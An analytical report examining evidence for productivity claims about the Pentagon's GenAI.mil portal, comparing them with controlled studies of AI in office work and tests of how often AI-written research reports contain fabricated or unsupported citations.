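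The later counts are hard to reconcile with these. At 180,000 sessions a week, the total should have reached about two million by late May. But CDO Magazine reported more than 870,000, citing a LinkedIn post by Michael's office, and a running total can't fall. In June CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of agents. Whichever count is right, an agent is easy to make and may do very little, so the number of agents is weak evidence of how useful they are.

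The GenAI.mil Task Force, a small team of technical experts under two captains, comes closer to producing evidence because it works inside operational units. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, wrote that its members joined the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg "to reduce workflows from days to minutes". That phrase, which also comes from a LinkedIn post, describes an aim at least as much as a result. Collins did not name the workflows or give times for them. Any gain would also partly reflect having experts on hand to set up the tools, which an ordinary office doesn't have. A fair calculation would count the experts' hours as a cost.

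One of the task force's captains said it also finished first among 57 teams at a weekend hackathon. This is good evidence that its members can build software quickly. Finding out whether a unit still uses that software six months later, and what it saves, would require a follow-up.

Michael described the Pentagon's case studies as a way to learn "what are the things people are using it for" and then spread those uses through the department. That is sensible, since a clerk who sees how another office drafts job descriptions may save an afternoon. But a collection of successful uses omits offices that tried the same thing and gave up, and an evaluation would have to include them.

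CDAO's June announcement shows how uninformative the usual phrases are. CDAO repeated that GenAI.mil was "cutting many tasks from months to days". A paragraph later, it said that GAMECHANGER, the older policy search tool that was moving into the portal, often cut research "from months down to hours". Taken literally, this means the older tool was faster, though CDAO surely didn't mean that, and the tasks were probably different. For Pentagon policy searches, though, the fair baseline for GenAI.mil is GAMECHANGER, not the months of work required before that tool.

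### Can the Pentagon measure the gains?

Glassman said in April that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what people gained when they switched from typewriters to PCs and Microsoft Word.

He has a point about the organisation as a whole. Word processors changed who typed, how many drafts people wrote and how long documents became, and economists argued for years about where the benefits of office computers had gone. The comparison works less well for a single task, because an office could have timed the same letter on a typewriter and on a PC and counted the typing errors in both. The Pentagon can do this today with a leave request, a contract summary or a yearly report.

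Besides ordering "mission impact metrics", Hegseth's January memo requires that the under secretary for research and engineering receive monthly figures on operational cycle time for all seven Pace-Setting Projects, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

GenAI.mil is one of the seven projects and Michael is the under secretary, so if CDAO is following the memo, his office should already have several months of figures on how long some processes take. Glassman, who works in the same office, may have meant only that such figures will miss part of the benefit. That is true, but they would be far better evidence than an anecdote about an unnamed report. They would be better still if someone recorded the times before the tools arrived, which are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

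The Pentagon and the industry are short of computing power, which is a practical reason to want these numbers soon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wants to match the size of each model to its job. To do that well, he would need to know which jobs benefit from a large model and which do fine with a small one.

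### How the Wharton estimate reaches 17%

The Mack Institute estimate of "as much as 17%" at least comes with a calculation that anyone can repeat. Andrew Stiles and Serguei Netessine published it in August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil opened. They sorted about 1.9 million active-duty and civilian staff, excluding the reserves, into five groups. Without timing any military work, they gave each group the gain that researchers had found in a civilian occupation.

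| Group | Workers | Civilian stand-in | Assumed gain | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic office support | 132,220 | Call center workers | 14.0% | 6% |
| Intermediate office work | 69,612 | People doing mid-level writing | 40.0% | 8% |
| Technical roles | 26,322 | Programmers | 55.8% | 4% |
| Field-based operations | 824,666 | Physicians | 6.5% | 16% |
| Administration and knowledge work | 849,046 | Consultants | 25.1% | 65% |

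The first four columns come from the Mack Institute appendix, and the last follows from them. The total is an average weighted by the number of workers n in each group and their assumed gain g:

G = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + n₅g₅) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₅) ≈ 327,757 / 1,901,866 ≈ 17.2%

Stiles and Netessine also multiplied everything by 2,080 working hours a year, but that factor cancels out. Their result is equivalent to almost 328,000 extra full-time workers.

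Nearly two-thirds of that comes from the last row, where 849,046 people gain as much as consultants did in one experiment. The experiment covered selected tasks, but the calculation applies its result to every hour of the year, including meetings, travel and mandatory training. If tasks like those in the experiment fill 40% of each person's week, the formula for partial speed-ups gives a rise in total output of about 9% instead of 25%, and the estimate for the whole force drops from 17% to about 10%.

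The figure for field work is weaker. It covers 43% of the workers and comes from a trial in which physicians took longer per case when they used GPT-4. Stiles and Netessine acknowledge this in a note in the Mack Institute appendix, but they expected the delay to shrink with practice and fewer errors to eventually save time on rework. That may happen, but the only measured effect on time was a delay. Without any gain for field work, the overall figure falls from 17% to 14%. With both changes, it falls to about 7%.

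Other flaws make the estimate too low. The 40% for writing was a cut in the time per task, and someone who needs 40% less time can produce 67% more per hour. The civilian studies also used much older models than those now on GenAI.mil. So 17% isn't a firm upper limit, even though the estimate is worded as "up to" 17%. The plausible range is wide, and narrowing it would require measurements on military work.

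To get them, the Mack Institute recommends testing each process in three ways: with full automation, with people and AI working together, and with no AI at all, which it calls "abstention". The third test would supply the baseline that the official claims lack.

### What remains unpublished

By mid-June 2026 the Pentagon had published no figures on how often GenAI.mil's answers were wrong and no evaluation of the work it produced, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon did not respond when Rogelberg asked that month for comment on its claims. The September update that Harper reported again gave user totals but this time made no claim about hours or errors.

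When the War Department announced in February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, it cited "100% uptime since launch" as evidence of the portal's "proven reliability". Uptime is the share of time that a service is available, so it doesn't measure whether the portal's answers are correct.

When asked about hallucinations at the June event, Michael replied that there are risks in everything, that the Pentagon has written clear policies, and that 50,000 people had signed up for an hour of training with Google. That is about 3% of the users he had just counted. He also compared the portal to a web browser, where rules forbid certain searches. Such rules can stop staff from making improper requests, but hallucinations also occur in response to proper questions, and the useful measure for those is how often the answers are wrong.

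Officials gave no measured before-and-after hours for the 200-hour report, the best report in five years, the work at Fort Bragg or the tasks that went "from months to days". The services had run older chatbots for well over a year and could have used them as a baseline, but when Mazol discussed those "homebrew" tools, he mentioned only how many people used them. The Army is keeping access to its earlier models, DefenseScoop reported, so it could still compare them with the new ones on the same tasks.

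Some official evaluation of military AI exists but is not public. In July 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general listed a classified February report on how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, had integrated Maven, a system that helps find targets. Secrecy is easier to justify for Maven than for a portal where people write job descriptions. The Pentagon could probably publish error rates for routine paperwork without telling an enemy anything useful.

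## What do controlled studies show about AI and office work?

Civilian researchers have compared the same kind of office work with and without AI, a comparison missing from the Pentagon's figures. The most reliable studies are randomised trials, which assign the tool by chance so that the two groups should be alike in other respects. The results depend heavily on how much of the work the researchers examined. Gains are often large on a single well-chosen task, but over a whole working week they shrink to between one and a few hours saved. They are hard to find in pay records and company profits.

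### Gains on a single task

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from late 2025 with a task fairly close to a staff officer's work. The participants, 1,174 adults in Argentina, received an email from a fictional boss. To answer it, they had to read several sources of information, work out what was going wrong in a business and propose a solution in writing. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants could earn up to about $18 in gift cards for good answers.

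The assistant raised scores by 0.83 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) among people who had finished more than half of a degree, and by 1.24 among those with less education. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1.24 lifts an average person above about 89% of similarly educated people working without AI. Less educated participants with AI outscored more educated participants without it.

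These are very large effects, but the task suited the tool because it was self-contained and needed no knowledge of a particular organisation. A Pentagon budget paper usually depends on last year's version, a phone call with another office and the general's objections to the previous draft, and a model can't use any of that unless somebody types it in.

Two experiments from 2023 had already found large gains on similar tasks. As Cruces and colleagues summarise them, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cut the writers' time by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. When tasks suited GPT-4, the consultants completed 12.2% more of them and worked 25.1% faster, with quality gains of over 40%. The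 Mack Institute's estimate for the US military uses these two experiments for its figures on writers and consultants.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave consultants a task beyond GPT-4's abilities. The share of correct answers fell by 19 percentage points among those who used the tool, according to *From Automation to Augmentation*. (*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the drop as 19%, which would be somewhat smaller.) Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary of GPT-4's abilities a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. A consultant who had seen GPT-4 do well on one task therefore had no obvious reason to distrust it on the next.

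Newer models have pushed this frontier outwards. The Argentine task required people to diagnose a problem from several sources, and GPT-4.1, which was not the strongest model at the time, helped both education groups a great deal. But the frontier also depends on the user. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people studied a technical subject alone, some with a language model and some with traditional resources. The model helped on average. People who were good at questioning it and at filtering and verifying its answers gained the most, while those who were bad at this gained little or even lost. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would gain.

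### Gains over a working week

Laboratory studies assign people a task, but at work people must find out for themselves where an AI tool helps, and they spend much of the week on other things. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half of 7,137 office workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The software recorded how long workers spent on email, meetings and documents over six months, so the results don't rely on their own estimates of time saved.

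Before the trial, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, although they replied to about as many email threads as before. That average includes people who rarely used Copilot. For those who used it in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimated a reduction of 3.6 hours. They assumed that Copilot made no difference to occasional users, so this estimate is probably somewhat too high.

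The number of documents workers completed did not change, and neither did their time in meetings, even though they used Copilot most in Teams. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change how they handle their own inbox without asking anyone, whereas shorter meetings require colleagues to agree. The researchers could not see the content of any work, so the trial does not show whether the emails got better or worse. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft's research arm, but the findings about meetings and documents are unlikely to help Microsoft sell more licences.

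In a 40-hour week, 1.3 hours is a little over 3%, or a multiplier of about 1.03. A headquarters of 200 people would gain the equivalent of six or seven staff. That may well be worth the price of the software, but the multiplier is far below the 1.15 in the earlier headquarters example.

### Two British evaluations of the same software

The British government tested Copilot on 20,000 civil servants in the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year. Ministers told Parliament that the experiment had "a robust methodology", according to the UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025).

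The 26-minute figure came from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. They chose a range for their average daily time saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. Nobody timed any work, and the report describes no comparison group. Users could not answer that they had lost time using Copilot, so the average could not be negative. People who liked the tool may also have been more willing to answer.

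The figure of 26 minutes a day is plausible. It comes to a little over two hours a week, between the 1.3 hours Dillon and colleagues measured for everyone with access and the 3.6 hours they estimated for regular users. But the survey can't show whether the true saving is 26 minutes, ten or zero. It is better evidence that civil servants liked Copilot, since 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it.

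The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, examined its pilot more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). In the study, 300 staff kept diaries of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Unlike most surveys, the evaluation counted the time as a loss if a user threw the output away or did the task only because Copilot was available.

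| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

After the correction, drafting kept most of its estimated time saving, brainstorming lost three-quarters of it, and image generation showed a net loss of time. The correction can undervalue new tasks, because work that people did only because they had Copilot may still have been worth doing. But without it, an official who spent half an hour making an unnecessary picture that would have taken two hours by hand would be counted as saving an hour and a half.

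The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and a second analyst graded the results without knowing who had used it. People using Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes instead of almost 42, and more accurately. Emails took about as long either way but were better with Copilot. In Excel, the Copilot users were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had recorded time savings for data analysis. They made PowerPoint slides nearly eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without Copilot scored 5. With so few people, a single weak Excel user could explain the Excel result, so these results mainly show how a self-reported saving might turn out to be wrong.

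The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved with Copilot led to higher productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. However, productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so these findings don't rule out that Copilot helped.

### Feeling faster and being faster

The research organisation METR has measured both how much faster programmers felt they worked with AI and how much faster they actually worked. Programming differs from drafting memos, but people in other jobs also misjudge how long their work takes.

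In early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks on software projects they knew well, and researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval (the range of effects that fits the data) of 2% to 39%. The developers still believed that AI had sped them up. On average, they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points, according to a later survey report (METR, 2026).

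The 26 minutes that users in the British survey reported saving are only about 6% of a working day, so a much smaller error than the programmers made could account for the whole saving. The users may have judged better, since it is easier to tell how long an email takes than how long a hard programming problem would have taken, but their answers alone can't show whether they did.

METR began a follow-up experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the original developers took 18% less time with AI this time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI could have made no difference. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated an overall speedup of 6%, rising to 12% on tasks that developers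 had expected AI to shorten substantially.

The true gain was probably larger than METR measured. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and some people refused to take part. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off other people. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR now treats the results as only very weak evidence of the size of the gain.

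Pentagon testers could soon have the same problem. Once staff rely on the tools, few will volunteer to write a report without them for comparison, and those who do may not be typical.

### Why saved hours may not become more output

If AI saved a lot of labor, the effect might eventually show in how much people work or earn. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for this effect in Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records. Their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), combined monthly records through December 2024 with surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could strongly affect. It used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period, such as workers who adopted chatbots and similar workers who did not.

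Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. This was true even of intensive users and workers who reported large gains. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), workers reported average time savings of about 3%, or roughly an hour a week, which is close to the time saved on email in the Copilot trial.

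The Danish records don't measure output, so an employee on a fixed salary who writes twice as many reports in the same 37 hours would look unchanged. The study therefore rules out large early effects on pay and hours, but it could have missed a moderate rise in output.

Companies report a similar pattern in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey published in August. Eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but the share who said it had contributed to their company's operating profit had hardly changed in a year. Profit is an imperfect measure too, because competition may force companies to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, and managers have to guess how much of a profit came from AI. But if the gains individuals report were reaching the whole firm, that share should probably have grown as the tools spread.

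| Study | People and tool | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults, GPT-4.1, 2025 | Random group without AI | Scores up 0.83 to 1.24 standard deviations |
| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 office workers, Copilot, 2023–24 | Random group without a licence | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week; no change in meetings or number of documents |
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 survey answers, Copilot, 2024 | None | 26 minutes a day, by users' own estimate |
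| Department for Business and Trade | 300 diaries and 11 people observed, Copilot, 2024 | Users' estimates; a very small group without Copilot | Savings on drafting and summaries; mixed results elsewhere |
| METR | 16 programmers, early 2025 | Random tasks without AI | 19% slower |
| METR | 57 programmers, late 2025 | Random tasks without AI | 18% faster (original group) and 4% faster (new group), both uncertain |
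| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers, chatbots, to 2024 | Workers and workplaces without chatbots | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |

Error in self-reports explains part of the gap between individual and organisational gains, but real time savings can also fail to increase an organisation's output when staff use the time for other things. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade spent it on strategic work, training and, in some cases, a lunchtime walk.

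Some of the time AI saves goes into work that wasn't worth doing before. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was three times faster, but only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project barely needs one. Even the lower figures may be too high, because METR's own staff, who knew how wrong earlier estimates had been, reported smaller gains than any other group.

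The tools also add new tasks to people's jobs. Danish employers gave staff responsibilities such as overseeing AI and integrating it with other systems, according to a Chicago Booth summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). Checking work can take more or less time with AI. At the Department for Business and Trade, emails took less time to check with Copilot in about half of the recorded cases, while slides took more time in 30%.

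AI may save a writer time but take up more of the readers' time. Suppose it saves an officer an hour on a briefing but makes the briefing two pages longer, because adding text is now easy. If 15 people read it at two minutes a page, they spend an extra hour between them and the organisation gains nothing, though the officer's diary would still show an hour saved.

Queues can also cancel a saving, as in the earlier example of a paper that spends 18 days in review. In the Copilot trial, however, documents with several authors took 12 days on average, and Dillon and colleagues estimated that regular Copilot users finished them about three days sooner. Copilot may have helped people keep up with colleagues' edits. The trial found no clear effect on documents in general, so other researchers should repeat this result before anyone relies on it. If it holds, it would matter a good deal to a military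 staff, where many people handle most important papers.

### Do the trials underestimate today's models?

The large workplace studies tested software from 2023 and 2024, and current tools probably help office workers more, perhaps much more. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the productivity literature it reviews covers only tools that complete text or hold a conversation, not agents that carry out a whole task. In late 2024, a British civil servant might ask Copilot for a summary and paste it into a paper. A current agent can search the files, draft the paper, run the calculations and correct some of its own mistakes. Office workers have also had two more years to learn what the tools are good for.

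METR's two experiments suggest that results can change quickly. Within about half a year, developers from the original group went from being 19% slower with AI to 18% faster on the same kind of task. The exact size of the change is unreliable, given the problems described above and the sample of only ten of those developers, but the direction is believable.

Office work may not have benefited as much as programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can therefore train models on huge numbers of graded attempts. Computers can't check the advice in a policy memo this way. Models have also become better at writing memos, but trials of programmers could easily overstate how much.

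Better models also don't remove most of the obstacles to turning saved time into useful results. A stronger model will write an unnecessary briefing even faster, and decisions will still have to wait for scheduled committee meetings. Agents may encourage offices to redesign their work, but the older trials hardly tested this, because they gave individuals a tool without changing how the organisation worked.

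### How well the results transfer to military staffs

None of these trials involved a military staff, but much of the work is similar. A personnel officer, for example, writes emails and summarises policies as a civil servant does. Some differences between military and civilian work would raise the gains from AI, and others would lower them.

The best-measured saving, on email, may not transfer to GenAI.mil as it stood in mid-2026. Copilot worked inside Outlook and could read the user's messages. GenAI.mil was reportedly not available in an email inbox, so staff would have to copy each message into it and copy the reply back, which takes longer than typing a two-line answer.

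AI could be more useful in the military because staff often change jobs every two or three years, so many are new to their post at any time, and newcomers tend to gain most. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, summarised by Cruces and colleagues, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% to 34% among novices, with little effect on the most experienced. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* reports that during outages, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they had it.

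But that assistant passed on what the company's experienced agents knew. A new logistics officer needs the equivalent, such as the predecessor's files and the reasons behind last year's decisions. Much of this is on SharePoint, which GenAI.mil reportedly could not search, or on classified networks that the portal can't reach. A newcomer is also less likely to notice a bad answer. In another study that Cruces and colleagues describe, researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs AI business advice. The stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost, with no clear effect on average.

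Restricted data also makes people cautious. Some British officials used Copilot less than they could have because they weren't sure which information was too sensitive. Pentagon staff are probably more cautious, since the Pentagon has more categories of protected information and harsher penalties for mishandling it. However, Hegseth's order to use the portal daily encourages them to use it more.

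Models are good at following templates, so they should handle mandatory formats well. A performance report or an operations order has fixed headings, and a model can quickly fill in a first draft. The risk is that a form that looks complete hides a missing fact, which a blank space would have made obvious.

The largest difference may be the cost of mistakes. Let h be the hours that AI saves per document, q the change in the chance of a serious error, and C the hours it takes to repair the damage. The net gain per document is then

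net gain = h − q × C

If AI saves two hours on a task but raises the chance of a serious error by one percentage point, it saves no time on average once each error takes 200 hours to put right. A wrong date in a newsletter takes minutes to fix, but a wrong part number that grounds a helicopter for weeks could easily lose more than 200 hours. The harm from an error in a targeting document shouldn't be measured in hours at all. AI can also make serious errors less likely. In the small British test, people who used Copilot summarised reports more accurately than those who didn't, in which case AI would both save time and prevent mistakes.

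## How often are AI-written reports wrong, and who catches the errors?

The best evidence on how often AI-written reports are wrong comes from tests of deep research tools. Their citations usually lead to real, relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the sentences that cite them. In two well-known cases, outsiders found the errors in government reports after publication.

### How errors enter, step by step

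Suppose an officer asks for a report on how many repairs to Navy surface ships finished late in each of the past five years, and why. The model first breaks the request into smaller questions. In doing so it may drop a condition, for example by leaving out "surface" and counting submarines too. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured such omissions on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to cause errors. Gemini's deep research did not address about 19% of the separate parts of users' requests, compared with 4% for OpenAI's.

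Next the model searches, and it may use vague terms or stop after finding figures for only three of the five years. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify the errors in agents' step-by-step logs. An agent built on GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, stopped too early in 75 of 100 tasks from one test set. In another set, its main error was using poor search terms, which it did in 41 of 100 tasks. Stronger models probably search more persistently.

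The search engine returns titles and short extracts, and the model selects which pages to open. Sometimes it relies on the extract without opening the page. It may also pick an audit from 2023 over the 2026 update. People can also publish false material in the hope that models will find it, and opponents of the United States have an obvious reason to do this on military subjects. Accurate citations don't protect against this, because the model would be citing the false page correctly.

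Next, the model reads, and it might mistake the number of late ships for the number of late repairs, or fiscal years for calendar years. Reading seems to be the most reliable step as long as the model takes one document at a time. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to each other. Agents that extracted information from a single document or summarised it made errors of fact or citation in 1% to 15% of sentences. In one system, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made such errors in 62% of sentences.

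When the model summarises its notes into a report, it has to reconcile sources that disagree and deal with gaps. If it found no figure for 2024, it may make up a plausible one. Yu and colleagues tested a deep-research agent built on GPT-5, and 56 of its 100 runs had at least one error of this broad kind. The report drifted from what the user asked for in 51 runs and contained material that the sources didn't support in 25. In 10, the agent ignored a contradiction or relied too heavily on one source. Some runs had more than one of these errors. An agent built on Step-3.5-Flash drifted in 7 runs but added unsupported material in 80.

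Finally, the model attaches citations. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, in which facts and citations can get lost as notes pass from one agent to the next. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose with the main agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations. The rest were missing or incomplete citations, where the agent's notes supported the sentence but a reader couldn't trace it to a source.

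In the finished report, the invented figure for 2024 looks exactly like the real ones for the other years.

### How often the citations fail

The crudest error is citing a web address that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the addresses cited by ten models and agents, and looked up the dead ones in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves old copies of web pages. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no saved copy. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of these may once have existed.

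Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate, 13.3%. It cited 113 addresses per request, so a typical report contained about 15 that were probably invented. OpenAI's deep research had a rate of 3.5% and cited 41 addresses per request, so a typical report contained one or two.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks links, dead links fell below 1% of citations. Newer models also do better without it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that 94% of the links from Gemini 3.1 Pro and all of the links from GPT-5.4 worked.

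But a working link only shows that the page exists. Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC also had a model compare each cited claim with its source. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 81% of citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 49% of claims passed the fact check. The other frontier models scored between 39% and 77%.

The result is best read as how often a reader who follows the citation can confirm the claim, so it doesn't mean that half of the claims were false. A claim failed if the source contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the checking model's verdict was uncertain. The software also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, so a citation meant for one sentence could lead to three failures. Even so, a confirmation rate this low is worrying for a document that officials will sign.

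Zhan and colleagues separated fabricated claims from misattributed ones, which Onweller and colleagues counted together. A claim was fabricated if nothing the agent had found supported it, and misattributed if the cited source did not support it but another source the agent had found did.

| Deep-research tool | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
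| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |

The same three companies supply GenAI.mil. Error rates on ordinary requests should be lower, since the researchers picked tasks on which other agents had done badly, and a quarter of the 100 tasks had no correct answer. A misattributed claim may still be true. Even so, reports from a tool that fabricates one claim in nine on hard questions need to be read carefully.

A long list of sources is not a sign that a report is accurate. Onweller and colleagues let two models use their search tools between 2 and 150 times. As the number of searches rose, the share of claims that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many passages to combine. Another possible reason is that a model that has searched only twice makes fewer and simpler claims.

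### Does Google Search make the answers reliable?

The War Department said in its launch release that connecting Gemini to Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable" and that it greatly reduces hallucinations. The tests above contradict the first claim. Gemini could search the web in all of them, and it still cited pages that didn't support what it wrote.

The second claim may well be true. *ReportBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's and Google's deep-research tools wrote more reliable reports than models with ordinary search, which suggests that better searching can help. But none of these studies compared the same Gemini model with and without Google Search, or tested the government version on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon could do both in a few days, using questions whose answers it already knows.

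Web search also helps little with questions about the Pentagon itself. The number of trucks awaiting repair at a given base is unlikely to be on the public web, so staff have to upload the documents that contain it. If the results from the open-source systems apply here, asking for a summary of one uploaded document is much safer than asking for a report based on fifty.

### How often models guess when they don't know

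A search sometimes finds nothing, and the model must either report that or guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* benchmark measures models' tendency to guess, using factual questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to test what models remember without search tools, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of deep research.

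Artificial Analysis calls its main figure the "hallucination rate", and the name is easy to misread. It is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported in October that Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. That rate covers only the questions the model did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions.

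The highest rate in the table below is from November, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 65% to 79% | 59% | about 12% to 20% |

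The last column is calculated from the other two. Claude Opus 5.5's share of correct answers comes from its overall score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's share must be between Claude Opus 5.5's and Claude Fable 5.2's, because only Fable answered more questions correctly than Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra answers more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but it also gives wrong answers several times as often. The Gemini models more often leave a question unanswered, which may be more useful to a staff officer than the extra correct answers, because the officer can see what still needs to be looked up. The test questions are hard, so everyday users will see fewer errors, and GenAI.mil may run different versions of the models.

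The rates also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model. Two months later, Astra's successor had a rate of 59%, so an office can't assume that each update will reduce guessing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes much of the guessing to how the industry scores models. Most rankings count only correct answers, so a guess can raise a model's score but "I don't know" can't. In OpenAI's example, one of its older models answered 24% of another set of questions correctly and 75% wrongly. A second older model answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 52%. A ranking by correct answers would put the first model ahead, though most people would prefer a report written by the second.

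### What has gone wrong in official reports

In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health from its "Make America Healthy Again" commission. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the report's more than 500 sources did not seem to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes was listed as first author of one, a paper on anxiety in adolescents, but said she had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the report with a corrected version, but did not confirm that anyone had used AI.

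Seven in 500 is about 1.4%, far below most of the failure rates in the tests, but it was enough to make the references the main story about the report.

The consulting firm Deloitte had a similar problem in Australia, where the government had paid it about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book she had never written. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The government said the recommendations had not changed, which may be because the false references concerned minor points or because the recommendations never depended much on the evidence.

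Both reports had passed whatever internal review they received. Journalists caught the errors in one, and a specialist who happened to know the literature caught them in the other. The cases can't show how common such errors are, because nobody counts the reports whose errors went unnoticed.

No confirmed case of this kind from the US military appears to have become public by early December 2026, but that is only weak evidence that there have been none. Many Pentagon reports go to a few congressional committees and get little attention elsewhere, so someone like Rudge may never see them.

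### What a small error rate would mean for Congress

Suppose a report makes 120 factual claims, the model gets 3% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the mistakes. The draft then has 3.6 errors on average, and about 1.1 remain after review. If the errors are independent, about two-thirds of such reports go out with at least one error.

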